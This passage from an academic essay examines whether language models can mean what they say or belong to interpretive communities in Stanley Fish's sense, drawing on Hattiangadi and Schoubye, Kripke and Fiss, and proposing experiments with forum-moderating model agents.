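The point about "bat" holds only for the model's input. As a model processes a sentence, it combines each token's numbers with those of the surrounding words, so its internal activity for "bat" differs between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. Kwon's probe showed that this activity can also carry information about what a sender wants. This evidence weakens Hattiangadi and Schoubye's description of models but doesn't refute their conclusion. They could answer that carrying information about a meaning is different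 from intending it, and that Kwon's probe detected what the sender wanted, not anything the model meant.

Mandelkern and Linzen deny that a model needs the kind of intention that Hattiangadi and Schoubye require. They describe someone who knows of the mathematician Peano only from a mistaken web page. She can still refer to him because she got the name from people who use it for him, and a model might refer to him in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply, following Saul Kripke, that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer using it to refer to the emperor. Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, they show only that a model can belong to a linguistic community, and speakers of the same language can still interpret a phrase differently, as a tenant and a lawyer do with "quiet enjoyment".

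A simpler reply accepts the whole argument but holds that a model can reproduce a reading strategy without meaning anything by its words. When the building manager's assistant leaves the guide dog out of the notice, the visitor avoids a complaint, whether or not the assistant meant anything. A researcher can check whether the assistant's omissions follow the rules' purposes across many such rules. Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves accept that people can learn from a model's outputs by treating them as a competent speaker's words. They call the meaning that readers supply in this way "ersatz meaning", and a verdict with only this kind of meaning can still agree with a lawyer's.

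Their thought experiment about English* is compatible with this reply. English* has the same grammar as English, but its sentences mean quite different things. If its text also had the same statistical patterns, a model trained on it would plausibly end up with the same internal numbers as one trained on English. If they are right, nothing inside the model determines what its verdicts are about. But its verdicts would still agree, sentence by sentence, with those of lawyers who speak either language, and the experiments measure only that agreement.

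But the reply doesn't show that a model is a member. Fish holds that members usually have to judge readings right or wrong, and a system whose outputs assert nothing makes no judgments. Someone who accepts the objection should say that a model can learn a community's strategies and apply them to new cases without belonging to it.

*Generative Theories, Pretrained Responses* (2024), an essay on language models and the humanities, makes the contrast between people and models less sharp. It points out that people also produce language based on what they have read, and it treats the human self as entangled with systems of text. This is a fair warning against imagining that human readers get their interpretations from a private source. But the point doesn't answer Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who can agree that people learn their intentions from others and still hold that models have none.

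### Circularity and change in Fish's theory

Fish's account is the more favourable to models, so its weaknesses affect their case for membership. One weakness is that its explanations can be circular. If two critics agree because they belong to the same community, and the only sign that they belong to it is that they agree, the community explains nothing. Fish's blackboard demonstration avoids this problem because anyone could have looked up who was taking the course on religious poetry before hearing any interpretations. A roll of qualified lawyers or a forum's list of moderators also identifies members independently of how they read.

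Models have no such list. If a model counts as a member because it reads like a lawyer, its membership can't also explain why it reads like one. Its training might, and a researcher can test that separately. She could train two base models on the same text, except that only one also gets court judgments, and write down in advance the cases on which they should differ. If only the model with the judgments agreed with lawyers on those cases, the judgments would explain the agreement, and calling the model a member would add nothing to that explanation.

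Another difficulty is explaining how a community's strategies change. If they determine what members find in a text, it is hard to see how a text could ever show members that the strategies need revising. When Fish reprinted *Fish v. Fiss* in a book, he placed an essay called "Change" directly after it. He also told Parker that the structures of authority in science can change, though more slowly than those in literary criticism, and that intelligent design might one day count as science. These remarks to Parker don't explain what causes such changes.

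Fish's essay on Martinez takes a more helpful example from Donald Schön. Researchers trying to make a synthetic-bristle paintbrush deliver paint smoothly made no progress until one of them remarked that a paintbrush is a kind of pump. They then began to study the channels between the bristles instead of the bristles. So a member can change how colleagues see a problem by suggesting a comparison from another practice. But the researchers could also see whether the paint flowed. Critics and judges have no equally independent check, because on Fish's account whatever they notice in a text depends on strategies they already have. Fiss's moments of reflection partly make up for this, since a judge who deliberately compares two interpretations may reject the one her training first suggested.

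A model could make a remark like the one about the pump, and a community might change its readings in response. But the model would be an odd kind of member if its own readings stayed the same in every later conversation until a developer retrained it.

### Models as a community of their own

Even if models don't belong to any human community, they might form one of their own. They learn from overlapping text, developers train them by similar methods, and, as Kohli found, they often make the same mistakes. Members of a community, as Fish describes it, needn't have met. Two Christians who have never heard of each other may find the same prophecy of Jesus in an Old Testament passage, because both learned to read it in light of the New Testament. Similar training might be enough to make models a community in the same way.

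However, shared errors are weak evidence of a shared way of reading, since they could come from the same gaps in knowledge. Models also differ considerably in how they read rules, as the experiments with house rules and with Anthropic's principles showed. Human members of a community also disagree, but the differences between models still count against treating all models as one community.

Models from a single developer are better candidates. The developer's written principles resemble disciplining rules, and the developer can correct any model that departs from them. But Fiss also requires members to accept the rules as authoritative. Training adjusts a model until it complies, which doesn't show that the model accepts them.

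Better evidence would be that models pass readings on to one another and hold one another to them. A researcher could set up a forum moderated by ten model agents that share a record of past decisions. She would tell them to apply an unusual reading, for example that "No advertising" forbids any mention of a price, then replace all ten, one at a time, with agents that never received this instruction. Suppose new agents working alone apply the unusual reading in 10% of relevant cases. If the final ten applied it in 85%, the group would have passed it on, whereas a fall back to 10% would mean that only the original instruction had sustained it. The researcher would also need a second forum that began with a different unusual reading, to check that the agents weren't just drifting toward a reading they all find natural.

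The replacements might still be copying the record without correcting one another. To test this, the researcher could make one agent depart from the reading and see whether the others object, and whether their objections change its decisions on cases unlike any in the record. She could also change the forum so that the reading no longer suited it, perhaps by adding a section where members sell used tools and have to state prices. If the agents then revised the reading without being told to, they would be doing much of what human moderators do when a practice changes. The main remaining doubts about calling them a community would be whether they mean anything by what they write and whether they care about the forum.
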